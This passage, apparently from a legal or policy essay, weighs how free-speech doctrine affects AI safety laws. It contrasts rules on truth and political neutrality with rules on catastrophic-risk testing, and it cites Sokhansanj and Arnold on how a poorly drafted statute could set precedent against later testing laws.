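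The second argument is stronger for rules on truth and neutrality, where the danger of abuse is clear and officials have no agreed standard to apply. The first is stronger for rules on catastrophic risks. But even for those risks, legislatures can require tests, security and limits on a model's actions without regulating ideas, so the doctrine blocks less than its critics suggest. It still makes subtle manipulation hard to regulate, and it may keep a state from requiring developers to publish frank predictions of danger.

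Supporters of safety laws also have a practical reason to keep truth and neutrality requirements out of their bills. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create precedent that makes better ones harder to defend. If a single duty to build "responsible" models covered both political neutrality and tests for cyberattacks, a court might strike down the whole duty, and developers could cite the ruling against the next testing law.
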